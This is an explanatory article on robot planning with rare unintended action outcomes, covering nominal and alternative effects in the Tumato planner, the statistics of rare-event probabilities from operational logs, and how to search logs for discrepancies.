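# Finding rare unintended outcomes of actions from logs and experts when probabilities are unavailable

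## Intended and unintended outcomes of an action

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing, in advance, the actions that will bring a robot or software agent to its goal. A program called a planner makes this choice using a model of the situations that can arise, the actions open to the agent, and the result of each action. The results are the hard part to model because the people who design an action have one result in mind, but almost every action in the physical world can have others. For example, when a gripper closes on a cup, the cup may slip out.

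An *unintended outcome* is a real-world result of an action other than the one its designers intended. Some unintended outcomes happen every day, and anyone who watches the machine soon learns how often. Others are easy to foresee but too rare for anyone to estimate their probabilities reliably. Leaving these rare outcomes out of the model is dangerous because a planner can guard only against results that the model contains. Including them requires a way to find them and a way to plan without knowing their probabilities.

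### The factory robot

*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) examines the problem using a battery-powered robot that carries small workpieces between workstations in an automated demonstration factory. The robot has a conveyor belt on top and docks at a workstation to load or unload a piece. People walk on the same floor with no barrier separating them from the robot, so a belt that runs at the wrong moment can drop a piece next to someone.

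A *state* describes the situation in terms the planner can use. This robot's state has four variables: its location (corridor, charger, workstation 1 or workstation 2), battery (low or ok), load (loaded or free) and conveyor (on or off), giving 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. A monitoring program translates the sensor readings into these values while the robot runs. The planner cannot take into account anything the variables leave out, such as the weight of a workpiece or a part lying on the floor.

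An *action* is the smallest unit of behaviour that the planner handles. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the robot can start it, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes to the state. For example, the precondition of move_to_workstation_1 is that the robot is in the corridor, and its effect is that the robot is at workstation 1. Variables that do not appear in an action's effects keep their values.

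The action receive_workpiece is the most instructive of the robot's eight actions. Its preconditions are that the robot is at workstation 1 and carries nothing. The intended outcome is that the conveyor is on and the robot is loaded, but Vermaelen and Holvoet also list two unintended outcomes.

| Outcome of receive_workpiece | Conveyor | Load |
|---|---|---|
| The piece arrives on the robot, as intended | on | loaded |
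| The piece gets stuck, for example because of an odd shape | on | free |
| The whole conveyor blocks, for example under too heavy a piece | off | free |

If the belt was off when the robot docked, the blocked conveyor leaves the state unchanged (workstation 1, no load, belt off), because no variable has the value "blocked". In the model, the robot is still ready to receive a piece. The natural next step is to try again, which helps only if the blockage clears by itself. The choice of state variables therefore limits which unintended outcomes a modeller can express.

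Unintended outcomes also change what a planner has to produce. If every action worked, a fixed sequence would be enough: move to workstation 1, receive the piece, stop the conveyor, return to the corridor, move to workstation 2, deliver. But if the piece gets stuck at workstation 1, the robot can still stop its belt and drive across the factory, and the sequence fails only at workstation 2, where the robot has nothing to deliver. A *policy*, a table or rule that gives the action to take in each state, avoids this problem. A robot at workstation 1 with an empty running belt can look up that state and try again. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, reduce execution to a loop of observing the current state, performing the action that the policy assigns to it, and observing again. Vermaelen and Holvoet ask for a complete policy, one with an entry for every valid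 state, including states that the robot should never reach.

### Three ways to model an action

The simplest model gives each action exactly one result. A transition function γ takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state, γ(s, a). For receive_workpiece, the modeller writes down only the intended row of the table. Ghallab and colleagues, whose book is a standard text of the field, acknowledge that this excludes accidents and execution errors. They defend it because such models are usually much simpler to build and use, and the errors that remain may be acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. This defence does not cover a rare outcome with severe consequences, and a rare outcome may well have them.

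A nondeterministic model lets γ(s, a) return a set of possible next states. For receive_workpiece, the set has three members, one for each row of the table. The modeller must supply every result that matters, which takes knowledge of the machine and its surroundings but no measurement of frequencies. Ghallab and colleagues reject reading the set as three results with a chance of one third each, because a uniform distribution is itself information about frequencies, which the modeller doesn't have. One drawback of the model, which Nau (2025) points out in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, is that the lists of effects can multiply. If an action can cause any combination of k separate effects, the modeller needs 2^k lists, or 1,024 for ten effects.

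A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a planning model in which every outcome of every action has a stated probability. The modeller supplies the same set as before and, for each member s′, a number P(s′ | s, a), with the numbers for each state and action summing to one. In return the planner can calculate what a policy costs on average. If the policy assigns action a to state s, the expected cost from s until the goal is

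V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [cost(s, a, s′) + V(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and V is zero at the goal. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected cost.

Every probability enters this sum as a multiplier, so an error in one can change the decision. Suppose that a blocked conveyor loses two hours of work (7,200 seconds), and that weighing each piece beforehand would prevent the blockage but take one second per piece. If one transfer in 1,000 ends in a blockage, the expected loss is 7.2 seconds per transfer, so weighing saves time overall. If the rate is one in 100,000, the expected loss is only 0.072 seconds, which is less than the time weighing takes. A modeller who has seen one blockage or none may be unable to tell which rate is closer to the truth, but the planner will return a definite answer whichever one is entered.

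Probabilities can also be hard to specify for reasons unrelated to rarity. Ghallab and colleagues describe a service robot that moves among four locations, any of which may become busy or free during the move. The move never fails, but it has 2⁴ = 16 joint outcomes, and each needs a probability. They get all sixteen from a single number by assuming that the four changes are independent and equally likely. If those assumptions do not hold, the modeller has to measure more than one number.

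Average cost may also be the wrong criterion. Ghallab and colleagues argue that in safety-critical applications, very unlikely outcomes are as important as likely ones. For example, aircraft designers have to deal with a failure in power distribution even though its probability is low. For some purposes, this argument would favour a set of outcomes over an MDP even if the probabilities were perfect.

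### Nominal, alternative and unforeseen

Vermaelen and Holvoet also describe an action by a set of possible effects, without probabilities, but they single out one as the *nominal effect*, which is the intended result. An *alternative effect* is an unintended outcome that is considered possible. The modeller enters both kinds in the planner's model. The planner, an extended version of a program called Tumato, uses only nominal effects to find a way to the goal, but its safety check requires every effect of either kind to be acceptable.

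In ordinary nondeterministic planning, the planner may use any outcome to reach the goal, but Tumato cannot rely on unintended ones. Vermaelen and Holvoet give the example of a robot on a grid that moves right and may end up in either of two cells it was not aiming for. An ordinary planner could choose a route that depends on the robot ending up in one of those cells. *Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments* (Vermaelen, 2023) argues that Tumato's restriction is closer to how actions behave in practical planning problems.

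Distinguishing intended from unintended outcomes requires the modeller to do slightly more than list the possible outcomes. The modeller has to judge that the alternatives are less likely than the intended result, but such a ranking is far easier to defend than a probability. The modeller also has to accept what planners call the *fairness assumption*, that an action repeated often enough will eventually have its nominal effect. In a later paper, *LTL Semantics for Tumato*, Vermaelen and Holvoet describe the bias toward the nominal effect as semantic rather than probabilistic, by which they mean this assumption. The assumption can be false, as when a robot is too weak to climb a slope and fails at every attempt. The 2023 paper advises changing either the model or the hardware in such a case.

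Listing no alternative effects for an action implies that it can only have its intended effect. Only three of the factory robot's eight actions have alternative effects, four in total. The action stop_conveyor has none, and Vermaelen and Holvoet state that they assume it never fails. For move_to_workstation_1, they include the possibility that the robot stays in the corridor because something blocks or occupies the workstation. They include no such possibility for move_to_workstation_2. They explain that this possibility depends on the workstation, which is reasonable, but a reader of the model cannot tell whether an outcome is missing because it was judged impossible or because nobody thought of it.

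An *unforeseen outcome* is an unintended outcome that is not in the model. Vermaelen and Holvoet mainly discuss unforeseen states caused by external forces, such as a push that puts the robot somewhere it would not have gone. They don't guarantee safety in these cases, since the push may put the robot directly into an unsafe state, but they do offer a way to recover. Because the policy is complete, it includes an action, stop_conveyor, even for a robot standing in the corridor with its belt running. When the robot is in a forbidden state, they infer that an external force put it there. This inference is sound only if the lists of alternative effects are complete, because the robot could also reach that state through an ordinary failure of its own action that the modeller left out.

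Whether an outcome is an alternative effect or an unforeseen outcome depends on whether the modeller listed it, so the same physical event may be either. A stuck workpiece was an unforeseen outcome until somebody added it to the list, which extended the safety check to it. Recovery is also limited, because a complete policy covers only the states that the variables can describe, and they cannot describe a workpiece lying on the factory floor.

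Some actions have no favoured result. If a robot flips a coin, neither heads nor tails is a deviation from the other, and calling one of them nominal would imply a bias that does not exist. Vermaelen and Holvoet handle this by modelling two actions, one with heads as its nominal effect and tails as its alternative, and the other with the reverse. A few hundred tosses would give a good estimate of how often each side comes up, but the stuck workpiece is harder to measure because that result almost never occurs.

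### Why the list carries no numbers

Vermaelen and Holvoet argue that a model should include an action's unintended outcomes as possible but leave out their probabilities. Effects in the real world are virtually never fully deterministic, because payloads differ in weight, floors differ in grip, and sensors and motors make small errors. Engineers observe the resulting deviations "after deploying and running the system for an extended period", or experts point them out. A model that has to support safety must include these deviations because they can occur. But they occur only sporadically, so Vermaelen and Holvoet conclude that accurate probabilities for use in planning cannot be obtained.

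They concede in a footnote that an MDP is the better choice for obtaining the policy if someone can determine the probabilities accurately. Their argument therefore applies only when the probabilities can't be determined accurately, which depends on the particular outcome and machine.

Vermaelen and Holvoet assert, without data, that if an outcome is sporadic, its probability cannot be estimated accurately. As a general rule, this is too strong. An outcome that follows one transfer in 10,000 is rare for a single robot in a demonstration factory, but a company with thousands of identical robots may see it every day and can estimate its frequency quite well. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many occurrences the records contain, and that depends on the number of executions as much as on the rate.

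The conclusion has better support elsewhere. Ghallab and colleagues independently reach a similar one, that assigning probabilities without detailed and extensive statistics on the results of actions is difficult and can even mislead. The later paper on Tumato adds that reliable probabilities, besides being hard to obtain, are hard to maintain in a changing environment. For example, the factory robot's conveyor blocks when a piece is too heavy, and the state variables don't include weight. How often it blocks therefore depends partly on the current mix of workpieces, and changes when the factory changes its products. The list entry "the conveyor can block" is still correct after that change, but a probability from last year's records may not be.

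In their 2023 paper, Vermaelen and Holvoet name long operation and expert advice as sources of unintended outcomes, but they take the resulting list as given and don't explain how to search either source, so the engineer has to supply the procedure. Given their concession about MDPs, the first step is to check whether the records can support a usable probability for each known outcome. An MDP needs a probability for every outcome of an action, so a single outcome without a usable one leaves the whole action without a trustworthy distribution. The engineer next searches the operational logs, which record states, actions and results while the system runs, for events that may have gone unnoticed. The engineer then asks experts, who can name outcomes that no run has yet produced. Planning starts only once the findings are merged into one list, with each entry written into the model as an alternative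 effect.

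## Why a few occurrences do not give a usable probability

The engineer can check whether the records support a probability with a little arithmetic. Suppose the factory robot receives 100 workpieces a day, so a month's log holds n = 3,000 transfers. The engineer wants to know p, the probability that a transfer ends with the conveyor blocked. Assume that p is the same for every transfer and that transfers don't affect one another. The obvious estimate of p is the number of blockages divided by n.

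### One month of transfers

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a month has 0.3 blockages on average. Blockages come in whole numbers, so no single month's count can give the right rate. About 74% of months will have no blockages, giving an estimate of zero. Another 22% will have exactly one, giving an estimate of 1 in 3,000, which is more than three times too high.

After a clean month, an upper bound is more informative than an estimate of zero. The probability of n transfers without a blockage is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

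p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three* because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. For 3,000 transfers without a blockage, the bound is 0.001, so a clean month is compatible with a conveyor that blocks every ten days or one that never blocks. The bound applies only to blockages, not to the chance of meeting some outcome that nobody has seen yet.

If the month contains exactly one blockage, the engineer can also put a lower limit on the rate. The exact 95% interval excludes rates so low that the chance of at least one blockage in the month would be under 2.5%, and rates so high that the chance of at most one would be under 2.5%. It runs from about 0.000008, or one blockage in about three years, to about 0.0019, or more than one a week. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower.

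A longer log reduces this factor only if it contains more blockages. With one blockage in three million transfers, both ends would be a thousand times lower, but the upper end would still be 220 times the lower. The next table shows how the factor falls as the number of blockages grows, and how long the robot would take to record that many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Blockages observed | Upper limit divided by lower limit | Average time to collect them |
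|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 100 days |
| 3 | 14 | 300 days |
| 10 | 3.8 | 2.7 years |
| 100 | 1.5 | 27 years |

The last row has a relative standard error of 10%, a common standard for a decent measurement. For a rare event, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so 10% requires np = 100 blockages, or a million transfers at this rate.

### A shortcut worth ten seconds

The precision the engineer needs depends on the decision. Suppose a check before each transfer takes 10 seconds and prevents any blockage, and a blockage delays the robot by 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. If p is the probability of a blockage in an unchecked transfer, skipping the check saves time on average when 10,000p is less than 10, so the break-even rate is 0.001.

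Suppose the robot made all 3,000 transfers without the check and had one blockage. If an engineer enters 1/3,000 as the blockage probability in a Markov decision process, the expected loss is 3.3 seconds per transfer, and the planner skips the check for a net gain of 6.7 seconds. But the 95% interval for the blockage rate includes the break-even rate, so skipping the check could gain 9.9 seconds per transfer at the lower end or lose 8.6 at the upper end. Some planners accept a range of probabilities instead of a single number, but the range must still exclude the break-even rate to settle whether skipping the check saves time.

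For this shortcut, a few more months would probably be enough. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the first 10,000 transfers will contain one blockage on average, and that count gives an upper limit of 0.00056. This is below 0.001, even though the rate is still uncertain by a factor of 220.

The log is least able to supply a probability for the most harmful outcomes, because they require the most data. If the bad outcome loses C seconds and the shortcut saves B seconds, the break-even rate is B/C, and by the rule of three it takes about 3C/B clean transfers to show that the true rate is lower. The three-hour blockage requires 3,000 clean transfers. A breakdown that stops the line for twelve days, or about a million seconds, requires 300,000, which is more than eight years of clean operation.

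### Records that cannot be pooled

The calculations so far have treated all 3,000 transfers as repetitions of one experiment. But an MDP has separate probabilities for each state in which an action can start, and the robot can start receive_workpiece in four states, because battery and conveyor have two values each. If the transfers divide evenly, each state has 750. The upper bound on the probability of a blockage is then 0.004, four times the break-even rate, in a state where none was observed, and the interval is 0.00003 to 0.0074 in a state where one was observed.

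The engineer can recombine the four groups by assuming that the battery level and the previous state of the belt do not affect blockages. This may well be right, but the log is too small to test it, so the engineer must rely on judgement about the machine. Adding a state variable for weight would describe the cause of blockages better, but it would divide the data again.

These formulas should use the *exposure*, the number of executions in which the outcome could have occurred. Suppose that only heavy pieces can block the conveyor and that one piece in 100 is heavy. A month with 3,000 pieces and no blockages then contains only 30 relevant trials, and the upper bound on the blockage rate for heavy pieces is almost 10%. If next month's orders are all heavy, the 2,970 light pieces in the log do not help estimate the risk of a blockage.

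Changes over time also reduce the sample. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) argues that a measured software failure rate applies only to the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same pattern of use. After any change, the count of failure-free hours must restart unless someone can justify keeping the old hours. Under this rule, a robot that gets new software every month never has more than 3,000 usable transfers. A new floor can have a similar effect if it changes how the robot docks.

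Daniels and Tudor also doubt that the probability of failure stays constant when nothing changes. In one example, a program adds one to a 16-bit counter on each run. It works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps around to zero. After those 65,535 successes, the rule of three would put the probability of failure on the next run below 0.00005, even though that run is certain to fail. For the same reason, they reject the idea that a million copies running for an hour each are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. A large fleet of new robots can accumulate operating hours quickly, but those hours provide no information about worn belts.

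These examples show that the constant-rate assumption can fail badly, though it may be a fair approximation for a conveyor that jams on an occasional heavy piece. Where the assumption fails, the intervals calculated above are too narrow.

### Rates far below one in 10,000

The most demanding applications require failure rates too low for any realistic test to measure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it is still about 114 years.

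Developers can instead repair each bug as it appears and use a *reliability growth model* to extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the mission requirement. The fitted curve reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these figures assume that the curve continues to hold where there are no data.

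The approach fails because frequent faults appear and get repaired first, leaving the rare ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution. The same pattern should appear in a factory that redesigns its conveyor after each blockage, with each remaining cause rarer than the last.

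Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test can be tested in a manageable time. If it gets one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it, the test takes 1.3 years. Tests of a robot can be sped up only partly, because a physical workpiece still has to travel along a belt. A test rig that made one transfer a minute, day and night, would complete a million transfers in just under two years instead of 27. The result would apply to the factory only if the rig handled the same mix of pieces with equally worn belts.

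Another way to estimate a very small probability is to multiply larger ones. If an accident requires two failures, and each has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the product is 10⁻¹⁰. This is correct only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli note that the true rate of joint failures could be 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, and a hundred years of testing would most likely not reveal it. Knight and Leveson had already commissioned 27 versions of the same program, run them on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

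Littlewood and Strigini show that combining different kinds of evidence, such as a long test and a development team's good record, still gives only modest confidence in a system. If a development method has met its target in all n past projects, and the assessor had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1/12 chance, about 8%, that the new product falls short. Adding a long test without failures raises the assessor's confidence, but by far less than the several orders of magnitude that the strictest requirements call for.

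### What 271 million driverless miles can measure

In the early 1990s, few copies of a given aircraft program were in use. Driverless taxis now accumulate far more operating experience than was possible then, so they are a good test of whether enough data solves the problem.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, which is the rule of three again. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, it would need about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent, the distances are 3.9 million and 125 million miles.

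By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes rates for several classes of crash, regardless of fault, next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The table shows approximate crash counts derived from Waymo's percentages, with ranges calculated by the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its own intervals.

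| Crash class | Waymo crashes | Rate per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 |

The fleet's rates of injury crashes and airbag crashes are known well enough for almost any purpose. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is uncertain by a factor of 14, although even the upper limit is less than a sixth of the human benchmark. Knowing that human drivers do worse would not be enough for a planner that had to weigh such a crash against a shorter route, because it would need the rate itself.

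Waymo does not report deaths as a separate class because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even with no deaths, its record would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the national benchmark that Kalra and Paddock used. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, the 8.8 billion miles would take 42 years. They would take longer if the fleet's death rate is below the human one, because deaths would then accumulate more slowly, a difficulty that Kalra and Paddock had predicted.

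Splitting the data has the same effect for Waymo as for the factory robot. Waymo has recorded seven pedestrian crashes with an injury, so their rate is uncertain by a factor of five. In Atlanta the fleet had driven 8.6 million miles with no serious-injury crash, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have had a 15% chance of having none. Most of Waymo's analyses also pool every software release to date. Waymo correctly explains that dividing the miles further would reduce statistical power, but pooling means the published rates are averages over software that has since changed.

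*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million miles up to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers overall but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate crash rates for other companies, because they have to report their crashes but not their mileage.

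### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian statistician would object that a probability is always available. Bayesians begin with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what they believe about p before seeing the data, and update it. A convenient choice is the beta distribution with parameters a and b, which works like an earlier record of a blockages and b clean transfers. After x blockages in n further transfers, the probability that the next transfer ends in a blockage is

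(a + x)/(a + b + n).

The table applies this formula to the month of 3,000 transfers. The first three priors are all attempts to express ignorance.

| Prior | After no blockage | After one blockage |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.00033 | 0.00067 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.00017 | 0.00050 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.00037 |
| a = 1, b = 9,999 | 0.00008 | 0.00015 |

The objection holds for the original shortcut, because every number in the table is below the break-even rate of 0.001 and the robot should therefore skip the check under any of these priors. But if a blockage wasted 100,000 seconds, the break-even rate would fall to 0.0001. After a month without blockages, the engineer would then keep the check under the first two priors and drop it under the other two. With no blockages and a weak prior, the formula is close to a/n, where n comes from the log and a comes entirely from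 the engineer.

Littlewood and Strigini, who favour Bayesian methods, reach the same conclusion for longer time spans. Under one prior meant to represent ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours, so 1,000 hours without failure support a prediction of about 1,000 more. They also ask what an assessor would have to believe before the test to conclude, after the same 1,000 hours, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In their most favourable example, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

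The engineer can avoid choosing a complete prior by committing to one statement about p and assuming the worst about everything else, which gives a *conservative Bayesian bound*. Suppose the engineer will say only that there is an even chance the blockage rate is 1 in 10,000 or less. Of all the priors that agree with this statement, the worst puts half its weight on exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other half on about 1 in 1,900. Putting the second half on a higher rate would raise the probability of a blockage less, because 3,000 clean transfers make such a rate very unlikely. The probability of a blockage on the next transfer is then at most 0.0002, which is low enough to justify the original shortcut but not the one with the 100,000-second blockage.

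However, if the month contains one blockage, the same statement about p gives no bound. The most pessimistic prior now puts the favourable half of its weight on a rate of exactly zero. The blockage rules out that rate, so all the weight moves to the rate that held the other half, which can be arbitrarily high. To get a bound, the engineer has to add a statement, for example that the rate is certainly below 1 in 100. If that is the only addition, the bound is that same 1 in 100. Experts can supply such statements, but their numerical judgements also contain errors.

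### Simulated blockages

A simulator can run more transfers in a night than the factory will see in years, and rare-event methods reduce the number it needs to run. Suppose again that one piece in 100 is heavy, that each heavy piece has a 1 in 100 chance of blocking the conveyor, and that other pieces never block it. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. The engineer can simulate only heavy pieces, count the blockages, and multiply the resulting rate by 1/100. This takes about 10,000 simulated transfers to reach a relative standard error of 10%, compared with a million if the engineer simulates ordinary transfers. Importance sampling is a more general version of this method that makes dangerous conditions more frequent and weights each result to correct for the change.

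For this method, the engineer must give the simulator the true share of heavy pieces, which he or she can get from the factory's order records, and a realistic account of how a heavy piece blocks a belt. If the simulated belt always turns, the estimate will be zero after any number of runs. Someone must therefore have found the unintended outcome and understood its cause before the engineer can use the simulation to estimate how often it happens.

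*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator for testing self-driving software. In about 6,000 test episodes on the planning module of Autoware Universe, an automated driving system, it reports 0.004 crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The module received the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of traffic lights, so the estimate leaves out every crash that would begin with the sensors missing a pedestrian. The reported rate is also high enough to measure without any special technique.

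Simulations built from past accidents have a similar gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software into the simulations. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about the kinds of crashes people have, but not about failures that only a computer would produce, because the reconstructed crashes included none.

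In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper and accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt then shifts from the number of runs to the test equipment, especially whether the program that judges each result can recognise a failure. They also deny ever proposing a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, below which nobody can establish a failure probability. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence one can collect about it.

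Real estimates of rare outcomes are still possible. In the conveyor example, the engineer can run 10,000 heavy pieces on the test rig in a week and use the order records to find how common such pieces are. This gives a defensible probability of a blockage caused by weight, without a simulator. It does not include blockages from causes that nobody tested on the rig.

### What safety standards accept

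Safety standards differ on whether engineers may assign a failure probability to software. DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, sorts programs into levels that require more or less rigorous development. Daniels and Tudor report that it warns engineers not to derive a failure rate from the level. It also offers no guidance on models that predict reliability from measurements of the development process, on the grounds that their results do not deserve confidence. Littlewood and Strigini criticised the same position in an earlier version of the standard. They argued that when a safety analysis requires an extremely low probability of failure, certifying the software on the basis of good practice does not show that it meets that requirement.

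IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows statistical evidence. An optional annex gives the amount of failure-free operation that would support each of four safety levels. For a protection system that acts only when something goes wrong, the highest level requires a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. The annex specifies 300,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, which is the rule of three applied to 10⁻⁵, the strict end of that level's range. For a system in continuous operation, the corresponding figure is 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years.

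Littlewood and Strigini describe a more cautious rule from British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, under which a safety analysis could never assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for critical software, however good the software seemed. A robot's planner could err on the side of caution in the same way by using the upper bound as the rate. After a month without a blocked conveyor, the engineer would enter 0.001 as the probability of one.

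This works for one outcome but not for a long list of outcomes. If the engineer knows of 20 things that can go wrong during a transfer and the month's log contains none of them, each gets a probability of 0.001. The model then predicts about 60 failures a month.

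## Finding unintended outcomes in operational logs

An operational log can reveal rare outcomes even when it is too short to estimate their probabilities from. The engineer searches it for *discrepancies*, differences between the state the model predicted after an action and the state the monitoring program observed. A discrepancy may be an unintended outcome of the action, but it may also come from a faulty sensor or a person who got in the way. The engineer has to find out which before adding anything to the model.

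### What to record

The log should have one entry for every execution of an action, including those that went as intended. Each entry should contain the state before the action, the action and its parameters, the predicted effect, the state afterwards, the start and end times, and the software version. Storing the prediction means the engineer doesn't have to reconstruct it after the model changes. The engineer can use the software version to tell which entries still apply after an update.

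The state recorded after an action depends on when the monitoring program reads it. Vermaelen and Holvoet let an action take any amount of time, so the program needs a rule for when a transfer has ended. If it reads the load sensor half a second too early, a piece that is about to arrive will look like one that got stuck. Their planner can also run several actions at once, provided they don't compete for a resource such as the motors. Any of these actions may have changed the state, so a log entry should name every action in progress.

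Four state variables are too few to reconstruct what happened, so the log should also keep the raw sensor readings from a few seconds before and after each action. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging docking misses, network drops, clock drift and recovery times from the start of a deployment. Network drops and clock drift are worth recording because they can cause discrepancies even when nothing physically went wrong.

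### Six transfers at workstation 1

The following invented log covers six executions of receive_workpiece with the same software version. Each began at workstation 1 with the battery ok, no load and the belt off, so the model predicted a running belt and a loaded robot every time.

| Time | Conveyor after | Load after | Other readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | on | loaded | Nothing unusual |
| 08:31 | on | free | Camera shows the piece caught at the edge of the workstation |
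| 09:12 | on | free | Camera shows the piece on the robot |
| 10:40 | off | free | Someone pressed the emergency stop |
| 11:27 | off | free | Belt motor reached its current limit |
| 13:50 | off | loaded | Belt motor reached its current limit |

The 08:05 transfer went as intended, and the other five are discrepancies. At 10:40 and 11:27 the transfer left the state unchanged, so a log that recorded only changes of state would omit both events.

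At 09:12 the load sensor missed a piece that was there. The engineer removes this entry from the search as a sensor error, but the sensor still needs repair because a robot whose belt is running and seems empty will try to receive another piece, which would run into the first.

At 10:40 a person stopped the belt, so the engineer classifies the entry as an outside disturbance. At 11:27 a piece blocked the belt. The planner's variables have the same values in both cases, and only the additional readings distinguish them.

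That leaves three outcomes of the action itself. The model already contains the stuck piece from 08:31 (conveyor on, load free) and the blocked belt from 11:27 (conveyor off, load free). At 13:50, the piece reached the robot and then jammed the belt. The engineer adds this unforeseen outcome to receive_workpiece as a third alternative effect (conveyor off, load loaded).

The new entry is correct but not yet very useful, because the jammed robot ends up in the same state as a robot that receives a piece normally and then stops its belt. The policy will therefore send the jammed robot on to workstation 2, where it cannot unload. The engineer can prevent this by giving the conveyor variable a third value, blocked, which raises the number of states from 32 to 48.

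### Comparing every variable

In *rule-based execution monitoring*, a program finds discrepancies by checking rules while each action runs and after it ends. For receive_workpiece, the basic rule is that the belt must be on and the robot loaded at the end. *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics* (Konečný, Stock and colleagues, 2014) adds rules about timing. When its robot waiter picks up a mug, the robot must start holding the mug during the action and still be holding it at the end. The robot can check this without seeing the mug, because a gripper with something in it cannot close completely. If the robot never starts holding the mug, the grasp failed, and if it starts but then stops, the mug slipped out.

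A monitor misses whatever its rules leave out. Konečný and colleagues' monitor ignores departures from the model that do not affect the current plan. This is sensible for a robot waiter that has to continue its task, but an engineer searching for unintended outcomes should keep those departures, since they may affect another plan. A monitor whose timing rules tolerate longer delays also detects fewer failures.

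In one simulated task in *Computing Numeric Expectations for Cognitive Agents*, Reifsnyder and Munoz-Avila had an agent collect blocks in a depot with a weight limit while another actor occasionally added more. Agents that checked only whether they could perform the next action failed in roughly 70% of 200 trials because they did not monitor the depot's weight. A log search should therefore compare every state variable with its prediction, including variables that the action is not supposed to change.

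*Conformance checking*, a technique from process mining (the analysis of event records from business processes), compares whole sequences of events instead of single actions. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) lists rules, token replay and alignments as the three main groups of techniques. Token replay steps through a process diagram event by event. An alignment matches the recorded sequence to the closest sequence that the process model permits and marks the events that don't fit. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignments as the state of the art.

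Suppose the model permits "dock, receive, stop belt, leave" and the log contains "dock, receive, receive, stop belt, leave". The closest match leaves out one receive, but leaving out either one gives an equally close match, so the alignment cannot establish which one failed. If the modeller has allowed the robot to repeat a receive, the sequence conforms and the method does not detect the failure. Conformance checking is better suited to finding missing or misplaced steps in a long task, such as when a robot leaves the workstation without stopping its belt.

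### Recording errors

The 09:12 sensor error was easy to recognise because a camera had recorded the same transfer. Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen (2025), in *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques*, had no second record when they looked for deviations in a manufacturing process at Omron. A single deviation could have several explanations, such as a timing fault in the recording, an operator doing two jobs at once, or operators temporarily swapping roles. Sommers et al. conclude that recording errors and real deviations may be impossible to tell apart without independent knowledge of what happened.

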